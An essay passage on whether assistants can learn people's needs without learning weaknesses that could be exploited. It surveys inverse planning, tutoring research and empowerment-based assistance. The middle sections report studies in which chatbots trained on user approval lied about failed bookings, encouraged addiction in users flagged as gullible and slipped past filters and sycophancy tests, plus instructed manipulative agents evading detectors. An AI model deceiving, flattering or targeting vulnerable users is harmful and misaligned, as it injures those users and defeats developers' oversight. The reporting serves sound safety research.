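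Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to the program because its designers chose which mistakes it could consider. If the real mistake is not among them, the program will attribute that mistake's effects to something else. When the program works, it reveals Alice's mistakes as well as her taste in food. A navigation app could use the results to send her down another street, and a donut chain could use them to choose where to open.

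Shah and colleagues tried to learn the mistakes from data, without listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan routes through small grids, where some squares carry rewards and others penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident or present-biased. To get around the theorem, the researchers still had to supply extra information or make an assumption about people. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 examples in which the rewards were known. In the other, they assumed that people are nearly rational, so the network started out as a good planner and was then adjusted to fit the observed choices.

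Each method's score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred wants. The version given known examples averaged about 90 percent, and the version given a near-rational starting point averaged about 86 percent. Without that starting point, the second version fell to about 3 percent. The same kind of network scored 80 percent when it assumed random errors and 67 percent when it assumed none. The network was an imperfect planner, and this lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. For a simulated person who made no mistakes, an exact calculation reached 98 percent, while the two learning methods reached only about 87 and 86 percent. No real people took part, so these results are better evidence of what the method requires than of how well it would work.

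Mistakes can even help reveal what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger one. The optimist's mistake shows which reward they prefer, but only to an observer who knows they are optimistic.

However, the most harmful biases may be hard to detect. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or overlook ice, traffic cones or parked cars, and tried to infer those tendencies from their driving. They estimated the tendency to ignore cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a car is serious enough that even simulated drivers who tended to ignore cars usually paid attention to them,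 so the bias seldom showed in their driving. This makes it as hard to detect for someone who wants to manipulate the drivers as for someone who wants to help them.

### Ways to avoid a personal estimate

A system can sometimes help people without estimating their mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider people who are still learning what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the person's mistakes fade with experience, a system can learn the best option by copying their latest choice. It cannot in general learn how much better that option is than the others, but a film recommender may not need that information. The gambler and the present-biased gym member are harder cases because their mistakes may never fade. A designer could give up reward inference, as some assistants do. Less drastic options are to ask people directly, act cautiously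 or estimate biases only for whole populations.

**Asking people directly** works well in the gym example if they are asked the day before. Both the effort and the benefit are then in the future, so present bias shrinks them equally and cannot change which is larger. The person signs up if and only if exercise is worth it to them. The helper learns about the need without learning about the weakness, which is possible according to the needs-and-weaknesses objection.

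But the helper has to assume that the person's earlier plan is the one to respect and that present bias is the only problem. Someone who overestimates what the gym will do for them will make the same mistake when planning the day before. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that even the order of questions can change what they say they value.

The helper must also avoid learning what the person does next. If it learns that the person signed up and then stayed home, it has found the present bias. Economists value such reversals because they reveal present bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that the bias is hard to estimate precisely from data that capture reversals poorly. So a designer who wants to keep present bias out of the user model must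 give up checking whether the help worked.

**Acting cautiously** means considering several explanations and avoiding advice that would be bad under any of them. In the example, a cautious system would not urge anyone to exercise, because the unbiased person would lose 1. The system then fails to help the people whose mistakes harm them most, such as the biased person, who would have gained 4.

Learning what people want from their choices also requires some limit on which mistakes they could be making. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without such a limit, any course of action could fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall, depending on what the person wants. The same uncertainty is less of a problem for sellers, because a seller who doesn't know which customers are biased can make the bad offer to everyone, and the unbiased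 ones will refuse it.

**Estimating biases only for whole populations** keeps individual weaknesses out of the user model. Suppose half of all users count later amounts at half their value and the rest count them in full, so the average weight is 0.75. A system that applied this average to both people who value today's workout at −1 would infer that each expects a benefit of about 6.7. Because that exceeds the cost of 6, it would recommend exercise to both, which would be wrong for the unbiased one. Designers give up accuracy for anyone far from the average. In return, someone who steals the data can't pick out the customers most likely to fall for a trap, although a seller could still design the trap around the average.

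The population estimate may itself be wrong. People may delay a task such as filing taxes because of present bias or because they expect an easier day to come along. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that an economist cannot distinguish the two from when people complete the task without making assumptions about how the costs and benefits vary from day to day. In one example, people have no present bias, so the correct weight on the future is 1, but plausible but wrong assumptions gave estimates from 0.561 to 0.819. A system that relied on these estimates would push people to do things they had good reason to put off.

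Heidhues and Strack find that it helps to ask people in every period what they would pay to be relieved of the task. In their example, five periods of answers were too few to be useful, and twenty were enough. But those answers would give the system a precise measure of present bias.

### Buyers who hide what they want

All these methods assume that people don't mind revealing their wants. Alon and colleagues model a case in which people have reason to mind. A simulated buyer chooses between an apple and an orange at different distances. A seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and uses this to set prices for a second purchase. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller infers that an apple is worth at least 8 to them and charges just under that. The seller can take most of what the purchase is worth to the buyer by modeling only their wants, without knowing their weaknesses.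 This isn't manipulation on Susser and colleagues' definition, since it exploits no flaw in how the buyer decides, but it shows that knowledge of someone's needs alone can be used against them.

Manipulation begins when the buyer models the seller's reasoning. A buyer who prefers oranges will pick up a nearby apple so that the seller thinks they prefer apples and lowers the price of oranges. The buyer does this without being programmed to deceive, because it maximizes its own reward using a model of what the seller will infer. A seller who anticipates the trick stops trusting choices that take the buyer little effort, and even a buyer who anticipates that can gain only slightly more. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a later overview by Alon, reports that too much of this reasoning makes simulated players see intentions in random or harmless behavior. The proposed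 defense is for a player to notice when its model of the other player has stopped predicting well and switch to a fixed strategy that makes deception unprofitable.

Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to mental-state modeling combined with conflicting interests, and say the modeling alone would not have produced it. Conflicting interests can also make it harder for a helper to learn by asking. People who suspect an assistant will use their answers to set prices have a reason to lie to it, and an assistant that believes them will get their needs wrong as well.

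## A chatbot trained on user ratings that learned to target gullible users

Companies that run chatbots can learn what users want from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If they train a model to earn more approval, they are assuming that people approve of what is good for them. A model trained this way may learn people's weaknesses without being told about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from 2024. Because that model is far weaker than current ones, the experiment is better evidence that such training can have this effect than of how often it does now.

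The model worked in four settings. In therapy talk, users described a problem such as gambling or drug use. In booking, they asked for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the error. In the third setting, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth they asked about politics. Training repeated the same steps:

1. The model holds 160 conversations per environment, each starting from a different invented situation.
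2. Another language model predicts how the user would rate each reply, from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An update makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

At first, a model could get higher ratings from all the simulated users by harmful means. Within a few rounds, the booking assistant was telling people that failed bookings had succeeded, or asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The advice chatbot left out the dangers of what users were considering, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. In therapy conversations, the model encouraged addiction, theft and violence.

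### The 2 percent

Few people in therapy want a chatbot to encourage their addiction, so Williams and colleagues next made most therapy users sensible. Each user came with notes, as if from earlier sessions, implying either that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions. The simulated ratings also differed. A gullible overspender rated the chatbot higher for approving of the spending, while an independent one rated it higher for advising against it.

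Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognize them from the notes and encourage their harmful behavior, while treating the rest properly. One comparison came from a model trained with 10 percent gullible users. In it, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days was struggling to stay awake at work. The model told him to take a small dose when his notes described him as taking the therapist's words as absolute truth, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

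Writing gullibility into the notes made the task easy, so the researchers also tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups.

| What distinguished gullible users | What happened |
|---|---|
| The wording of their message, fairly clearly | The model learned to cause harm faster than with the notes |
| The wording of their message, barely | It struggled with one exchange but had no trouble with two |
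| Nothing at the start, only how they replied | 75 percent of conversations with gullible users became harmful, and 20 percent of the others |
| A liking for red things instead of blue ones | It learned faster than with the notes |

Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" slowed learning because it made the safety-trained model more careful. If so, training taught the model to encourage harm in response to a word that had initially made it more cautious.

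In these controls, however, half of the users were gullible, which makes them easier to target. Suppose that encouraging a gullible user gains as much approval as encouraging an independent one loses. The model then does better by encouraging a user only if that user is more likely than not to be gullible. When half of all users are gullible, any cue that is even slightly more common among them is enough. When 2 percent are, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. Notes about blind trust in the therapist might be that strong a cue, but a slightly needy tone probably would not. The experiments therefore show that a model can find a rare group from explicit notes and a common group from subtler cues, but they don't show that it can find a rare group from subtle cues.

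### Larger models and subtler cues

Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behavior emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But greater size can either increase or reduce the harm. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of these settings and measured how much more harmful each model's replies became for gullible users than for others.

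In therapy talk, where the notes stated the user's vulnerability, larger models targeted gullible users less (a correlation of −0.84 with size). When the only clue was how a message was written, such as how much its writer seemed to want validation, larger models targeted gullible users more (0.81 for advice on risky actions and 0.72 for politics). Some of the difference came from telling the model that it was a therapist. When the researchers gave the advice chatbot that role, stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern was close to the one in therapy talk.

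These results partly support the same-skill version of the inseparability claim. A larger model is better at detecting that someone wants validation, and training on approval can lead it to use that skill against them. Yet larger models also responded more protectively when told outright that a user was vulnerable. Safety training seems to explain this, because two models with about 7 billion parameters but without that training behaved about as badly in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. All 11 models are old and small by current standards, and the users here were also simulated by language models.

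### Safety training and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data, but this reduced harmful behavior in therapy conversations only slightly. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and instead steered people away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

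Ordinary tests would not have warned the developer. Two tests of sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) and one test of toxic language often showed no change, even when all the training users were gullible. When only 2 percent were gullible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy chatbot much safer.

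Garrabrant's revised argument depends on whether an inspector can tell legitimate modeling of people from manipulation. In this case, an inspector using standard tests could not, but one who changed two lines in the restaurant owner's notes and compared the replies would have seen the problem at once. The inspector would not need to understand what goes on inside the model, but would have to guess which lines to change.

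### The reward and the cues

The developers rewarded this model for user approval, and in training it learned to use cues that were already in the text, although nobody had asked it to look for weaknesses. This is good evidence for the small-change version. In therapy talk, "satisfy the user" and "help the user" called for much the same advice for 98 percent of people, so a developer could easily have mistaken one goal for the other.

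Critics of the inseparability claim can cite the same experiment, because the reward caused the harm. The original model could also read the notes, and it almost always behaved properly in therapy conversations. After training, it still gave sound advice to users who rewarded sound advice. Eshuijs and colleagues found that the model could earn high ratings even from gullible users without harming them. For example, asking them questions also raised the predicted rating. A developer with a better reward might therefore have kept the notes and avoided the harm.

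But the cues determined who was harmed. If the model had been unable to tell users apart, encouraging everyone's addiction would have displeased 98 percent of them, and training would have favored sound advice for all. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the particular paid rater scoring it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. A detailed user model makes a bad reward more dangerous because it confines the harm to people whose treatment doesn't show up in average results. Deleting the notes would not fully prevent this, since the model could also learn about users from their replies.

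It is less clear that the model learned anything about weakness. It used a liking for red as readily as it used gullibility, and only gullibility is a weakness in decision-making. In both cases, it only needed to learn which users would reward encouragement. The simulated therapy users did not have to be persuaded of anything, because their instructions already specified what they wanted to hear. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of targeting than of successful manipulation.

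There is also little evidence of intent, which Susser and colleagues' definition requires. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, it also wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". But the researchers had repeatedly instructed it to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

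### The same model with different instructions

A helpful assistant can become manipulative without new training. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both honest and malicious assistants, changing only their instructions. The malicious assistants had to lead simulated users toward bad choices in eight kinds of decision, including how to invest and whether to report misconduct at work.

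One simulated user was considering reporting unethical behavior. He loved motor racing, his father had worked in NASCAR, and he had a dog called Barnaby. The assistant praised the father's integrity, warned that reporting could leave the user unemployed, and recommended a softer course that would protect "Barnaby's kibble supply". The example fits the same-facts version well, because none of these facts is a weakness and a friendly adviser might also have mentioned the dog.

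Simulated users accepted the malicious assistants' recommendations in 36 percent of scenarios when the conversation included an extra exchange, and in 15 percent without one. Assistants that planned their approach first met less resistance than those that simply contradicted the user. A detector that classified each assistant as manipulative or not never or almost never flagged an honest one, but it missed 73 percent of the malicious ones on average. Scoring manipulation from 0 to 10 and setting a low threshold reduced the miss rate to 20 percent.

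Pi and colleagues' study was a small hackathon project, and its simulated users may be easier or harder to fool than people. It also answers a narrower question than Williams and colleagues' experiment does. It shows that anyone could get manipulation by writing instructions for it, whereas Williams and colleagues got manipulation without asking for it.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy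 in check. It also thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had already conceded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The warning signs resembled those in the experiment. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that they were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off, but the company released it anyway.

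GPT-4o, however, flattered users in general, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that it learned to pick out gullible ones. The company did say that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode confirms that ratings can push a deployed model toward flattery, but it provides little evidence about whether they can also teach a model to target gullible users.

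### What real users reward

Real users seem to reward some of the same behavior as the simulated ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found, in experiments with 1,604 people, that participants rated sycophantic answers as better and put more trust in the model that gave them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one. But versions instructed to flatter more than usual did not get significantly higher ratings, so average approval may level off fairly soon as flattery increases. The average could still hide a minority who want much more flattery.

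In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regretting it. A developer can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not covert influence.

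Ratings need not dominate training, though. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in use, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common. The developers therefore did not train directly on predicted ratings and used them only to help rank candidate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows the risk of such training. A model trained heavily on users' "Love" reactions began to repeat "bye, sending love!", and giving those reactions less weight limited the problem.

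OpenAI's next default model is a better example for the critics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice specific to the user's symptoms instead of a more generic reply, such as to call a crisis line. So a model can get better at both recognizing vulnerable people and treating them well. But some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

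## Tutoring with a detailed or a rough model of the pupil

Designers of tutoring programs have disagreed since the 1970s about how much a program needs to know about its pupil, so researchers have tested the shallow-model objection longest in tutoring. In several experiments, they measured whether pupils learned less when their tutors ignored the facts that someone would need to mislead the pupils.

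### A pupil who subtracts the wrong way round

*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes BUGGY, a program designed to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it. BUGGY represents a skill such as subtraction as a network of smaller procedures. A pupil who has learned one of these wrongly has a "bug", which keeps producing the same kind of wrong answer. Brown and VanLehn report in *Repair Theory* that the group used BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY on the work of thousands of pupils and compiled a large catalogue of subtraction bugs.

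One bug is to always take the smaller digit in each column from the larger. For 52 − 38, the pupil can't take 8 from 2, so they take 2 from 8 and get 6. Then they take 3 from 5 and get 2, which makes 26 instead of 14. The same pupil will answer 61 instead of 59 for 83 − 24, but will get 58 − 32 right because both bottom digits are smaller than the ones above them.

The pupil needs help with this bug, but someone who knows about it could also use it to cheat them. Suppose a classmate offers to trade a card worth 52 tokens for the pupil's card, worth 38, if the pupil pays the difference in tokens.

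| Values of the two cards | Fair difference | What the pupil works out | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 and 32 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 52 and 38 | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| 51 and 39 | 12 | 28 | 16 |

When the cheaper card's value has the larger last digit, the pupil overpays by twice the gap between the last digits; otherwise there is no overpayment. A classmate who knows the bug can therefore pick the most profitable trade. Knowing only that the pupil is bad at subtraction would be less useful, because some bugs would make the pupil underpay. *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) lists one in which a child subtracts an extra 1 from the last column "for luck" and answers 51 to 83 − 22, which is 10 too low. So the detailed diagnosis is valuable to a cheat, and the inseparability claim holds only if it is also valuable to a tutor.

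### Explaining the error or teaching the method again

Sleeman and colleagues tested this in 1989, in three studies of high school algebra that Nicolson summarizes. Human tutors either identified a pupil's error and explained why it was wrong, or ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure again. The two methods worked equally well, and both worked better than no extra teaching. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that a simple program that re-explains the method would do as well as one that diagnoses errors, at least when the subject consists mainly of rules and procedures.

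Nicolson was not convinced, and tested SUMIT, a program that can recognize up to 20 bugs in each of the four arithmetic operations. He split a class of 9-year-olds into two matched groups of 11, and each child practiced subtraction for two half-hour sessions. One version of the program told children what had probably gone wrong. The other said "Bad luck, please try again" and explained the correct method only on request or after three errors.

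Test scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations with diagnosis and 0.30 without. A gain of 0.75 would lift an average pupil above about 77 percent of their classmates. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but children who received diagnoses got rid of significantly more bugs. A few weak pupils accounted for most of the benefit, including one who went from 5 correct answers out of 30 to all 30. The study's design also favored diagnosis, because children in the other group often got no explanation after a mistake, whereas Sleeman's tutors always explained something.

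A later randomized trial by Selent had a stronger comparison. In ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, some pupils received messages written for common wrong answers, while others had only the system's existing help. The messages made pupils ask for fewer hints but did not improve their learning. A diagnosis can also go out of date quickly, which makes it less useful to a cheat as well as to a tutor. VanLehn confirmed a prediction that pupils would replace some bugs with others within short periods.

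### What human tutors know about their pupils

Experienced teachers seem to manage without detailed diagnosis. In 1987 Putnam studied six of them as each taught whole-number addition to five simulated pupils and one real one. The teachers followed what Putnam called a curriculum script, a loosely ordered set of skills with activities for teaching them, rather than forming a detailed model of each pupil's knowledge and misconceptions, as Putnam had assumed they would. According to VanLehn's review of tutoring research, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, they typically moved on once a pupil had solved two or three problems of one type.

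The review also covers studies that gave tutors the information they lack. Tutoring improved when Wittwer and colleagues told tutors which correct knowledge their pupils had not yet mastered. But when Sleeman and colleagues gave tutors detailed information about pupils' misconceptions, the tutors typically did not change what they did or become more effective. Siler and VanLehn found that tutors who worked with the same pupil for a long time did no better than tutors who kept switching pupils. VanLehn concludes that tutors fill in missing knowledge but make little attempt to remove misconceptions.

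This is some of the best evidence for the needs-and-weaknesses objection. Tutors could use a list of skills the pupil has not mastered, which is a list of needs, but not a list of bugs, which is closer to a list of weaknesses. The pupil who answers 26 has both an unmastered skill and a bug, but a tutor who knows only that they haven't learned to borrow can still teach them how.

John Self, a researcher on tutoring systems, argued in 1990 that designers should bypass the full problem of modeling a pupil because no practical amount of computing would produce a complete and correct model. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model* (2010) cites Self's argument and adds that designers can still build a useful model. Self later wrote that people had once considered the user model central to a tutoring system, but that the difficulty of building reliable ones had helped put its role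 in doubt. If Sleeman and colleagues were right, designers lost little by giving up on a complete model.

Tutoring clearly works. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* summarizes a 2011 review by VanLehn, in which human tutors raised results by 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, programs that respond to each step of a pupil's working by 0.76, and programs that check only the final answer by 0.31. Attention to the pupil's working therefore seems to matter a good deal. But a program can detect an error in the third line of a calculation, and give a hint about it, without representing the belief that led the pupil to make it.

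### Trials of language-model tutors

The older programs could diagnose only catalogued errors. A language model can comment on an error that nobody anticipated, so it might have made detailed diagnosis worthwhile.

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) ran, in effect, a modern version of Sleeman's comparison. They recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the sides of a partly fenced field, and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer and another also saw a standard explanation. In a third group, people who made a mistake got the standard explanation plus two or three sentences about their own error from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth group discussed their mistakes with the same model, which asked guiding questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

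People who received a personal explanation did not score significantly better on the test than people who received the standard one. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and the personal group also had more to read. Still, the result agrees with Sleeman's. Participants rated feedback with explanations as more helpful than the bare answer, but they did not learn reliably more from it. This is another reason to distrust user ratings as a measure of help.

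People who had the guided conversations scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who received explanations, but only on questions like the ones they had practiced, and the result was barely significant. They also practiced for 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 in the other groups, so the extra time may explain the gain.

These conversations did involve some diagnosis. One participant thought that a 10-foot gate removed a whole side of the fence, and the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet. The tutor needed no profile of the participant to ask this, because the mistake was in the previous message. Asher and colleagues credit the extra cycles of practice and feedback more than the accuracy of the diagnosis.

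This is reassuring about what a tutor has to store, but less so about what it can do. BUGGY took years of specialized research, while a general-purpose model with a short prompt can now infer a misconception from one wrong answer. Leaving bugs out of a user model therefore protects the pupil only if the operator also deletes the pupil's answers. It doesn't answer the same-skill version of the inseparability claim, because the language model can already work out what somebody has misunderstood.

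A rough model of the learner can be better than none. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analyzes results for 770 students. All students had the same chatbot. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest. The algorithm described a student's mastery of a topic with three numbers: their starting level, the level they could eventually reach, and how fast they were learning.

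Students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam that they took without AI. Beginners gained 0.215, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with and without the algorithm completed about the same number of problems, but those with it spent more time and made more attempts, which Chung and colleagues think explains the gain.

A user model made up of three numbers and a choice among four difficulty levels is very shallow and cannot represent a misconception, but a manipulator could still use it. For example, a company that sells hints for a puzzle game could use the same estimates to give each player puzzles slightly too hard to solve alone. The system's records are also much more detailed than the three numbers. To estimate the numbers, it used a language model to assess students' conversations with the chatbot and their attempts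 at solutions, and it logged every edit to their code.

Elsewhere, the main obstacle has been getting pupils to take part. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced, and only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly as much as with Khan Academy's ordinary exercises. Pupils' messages gave the tutor little information for building a more detailed model of them.

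Personal information can even make teaching worse. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) simulated lessons in which larger language models taught facts to small ones playing pupils. Pupils with personalized teachers were on average 10.5 percent less accurate afterwards. Real pupils might react differently, and these models are small and old by current standards.

Other trials show that AI tutors can match human ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) found that 165 British pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human tutors, although a human tutor checked every message the AI drafted. *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but had no group that practiced alone. Both trials compare kinds of tutor, so they don't show how much a tutor should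 know about the pupil.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutoring. Only 20 explicitly modeled what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the model to change what the tutor did next. Ten of the 88 measured learning in real people, and one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material. The newer trials have given no good reason to overturn Sleeman's result, but that is partly because so few researchers have looked for one.

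### Is arithmetic like other kinds of help?

In all these subjects, the correct method is the same for everyone. A tutor needs to find out which part of it a pupil is missing, and teaching that part usually corrects the error too. Many requests to assistants are similar. Someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, or how to convert a recipe from cups to grams, needs an answer that would suit nearly anyone with the same question.

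Personal advice is different because the right answer varies from person to person, and we saw that a few facts about the user made such advice safer. But most of those facts concerned circumstances, such as debts and illnesses, so this difference alone doesn't show that an adviser needs a detailed account of how someone thinks.

Detailed diagnosis is more likely to help when a person has a wrong explanation than when they have a gap in their knowledge. In some early studies that VanLehn describes, tutors asked students what causes heavy rainfall in various parts of the world, uncovered their misunderstandings and corrected them through conversations designed for each one. VanLehn suspects that this approach may be unique to inquiry teaching, in which students work out causes for themselves. But people often want similar help from friends and therapists. If someone wants help replying to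 an angry sister and has misunderstood why she is angry, the helper has no standard method to reteach and has to find the misunderstanding. Someone who wanted to keep the siblings apart could also use knowledge of that misunderstanding.

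## Assistants that help without inferring what the person wants

Tutors often manage without a detailed model of a pupil's mind. Some AI researchers want to build systems designed to work without one, and their work is the strongest technical support for the shallow-model objection. One proposal limits which models of minds a system may form. Another gives the system an objective that doesn't include what the person wants.

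### The behaviorist genie

The first proposal comes from *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety and mathematics. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie could understand materials and machines in any detail, but it could model minds only in a few simple, approved ways. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's behaviorism, a school of psychology that explained what people do without discussing their thoughts.

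The restriction is meant to prevent several dangers. An AI that can't model its programmers in detail would struggle to deceive or manipulate them. It also wouldn't simulate a person so closely that the simulation became conscious. It would have more trouble redesigning itself, and it wouldn't reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.

Arbital concedes that this is a "very severe restriction". It would rule out several obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value, even when the AI only needs to interpret a command. Developers would also need to detect every attempt to model humans or anything they partly affect, such as tomorrow's traffic, which depends on what drivers do. One possible exception would let the AI understand some of its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate the programmers. This assumes that some level of detail is enough for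 following instructions but too little for manipulation, which contradicts the inseparability claim.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied on the same page that he would be astonished if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" to make AI safer. He thought this would require either a very well-coordinated world or a coordinated group that had taken over the world, along with the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that the restriction would help much. He argued that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

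How much usefulness a system loses is partly an empirical matter, and researchers working on the second proposal have begun to measure it.

### Counting what a person can change

Inferring what people want from their choices requires assumptions about their mistakes. An assistant can avoid this by trying to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. For a person in situation *s*, whose actions *A* lead to a future state *S*′, it is

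E(*s*) = max [H(*S*′ | *s*) − H(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the future is before we know what the person does, and the second is how uncertain it remains once we know. The difference is the information that the person's actions carry about the future. The maximum is over every way the person could choose their actions, including ways they never would.

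Suppose someone in a hallway can reach four rooms. Their empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers can single out one room in four. If a robot opens a door and the number of reachable rooms rises to eight, their empowerment rises to 3 bits. Now suppose they take an elevator that stops at one of eight floors at random, whichever button they press. Their destination has 3 bits of uncertainty, and all 3 remain even if we know which button they pressed, so their empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

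*AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment" (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the appeal of this approach with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to guess their goal opens door B. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

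They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and a robot could move the blocks. For comparison, other robots inferred the person's goal from how the person moved. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
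| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the robot no further clues. A wrong guess was worse than no guess. But a robot with a short, correct list of goals got people out of the center in about half as many steps.

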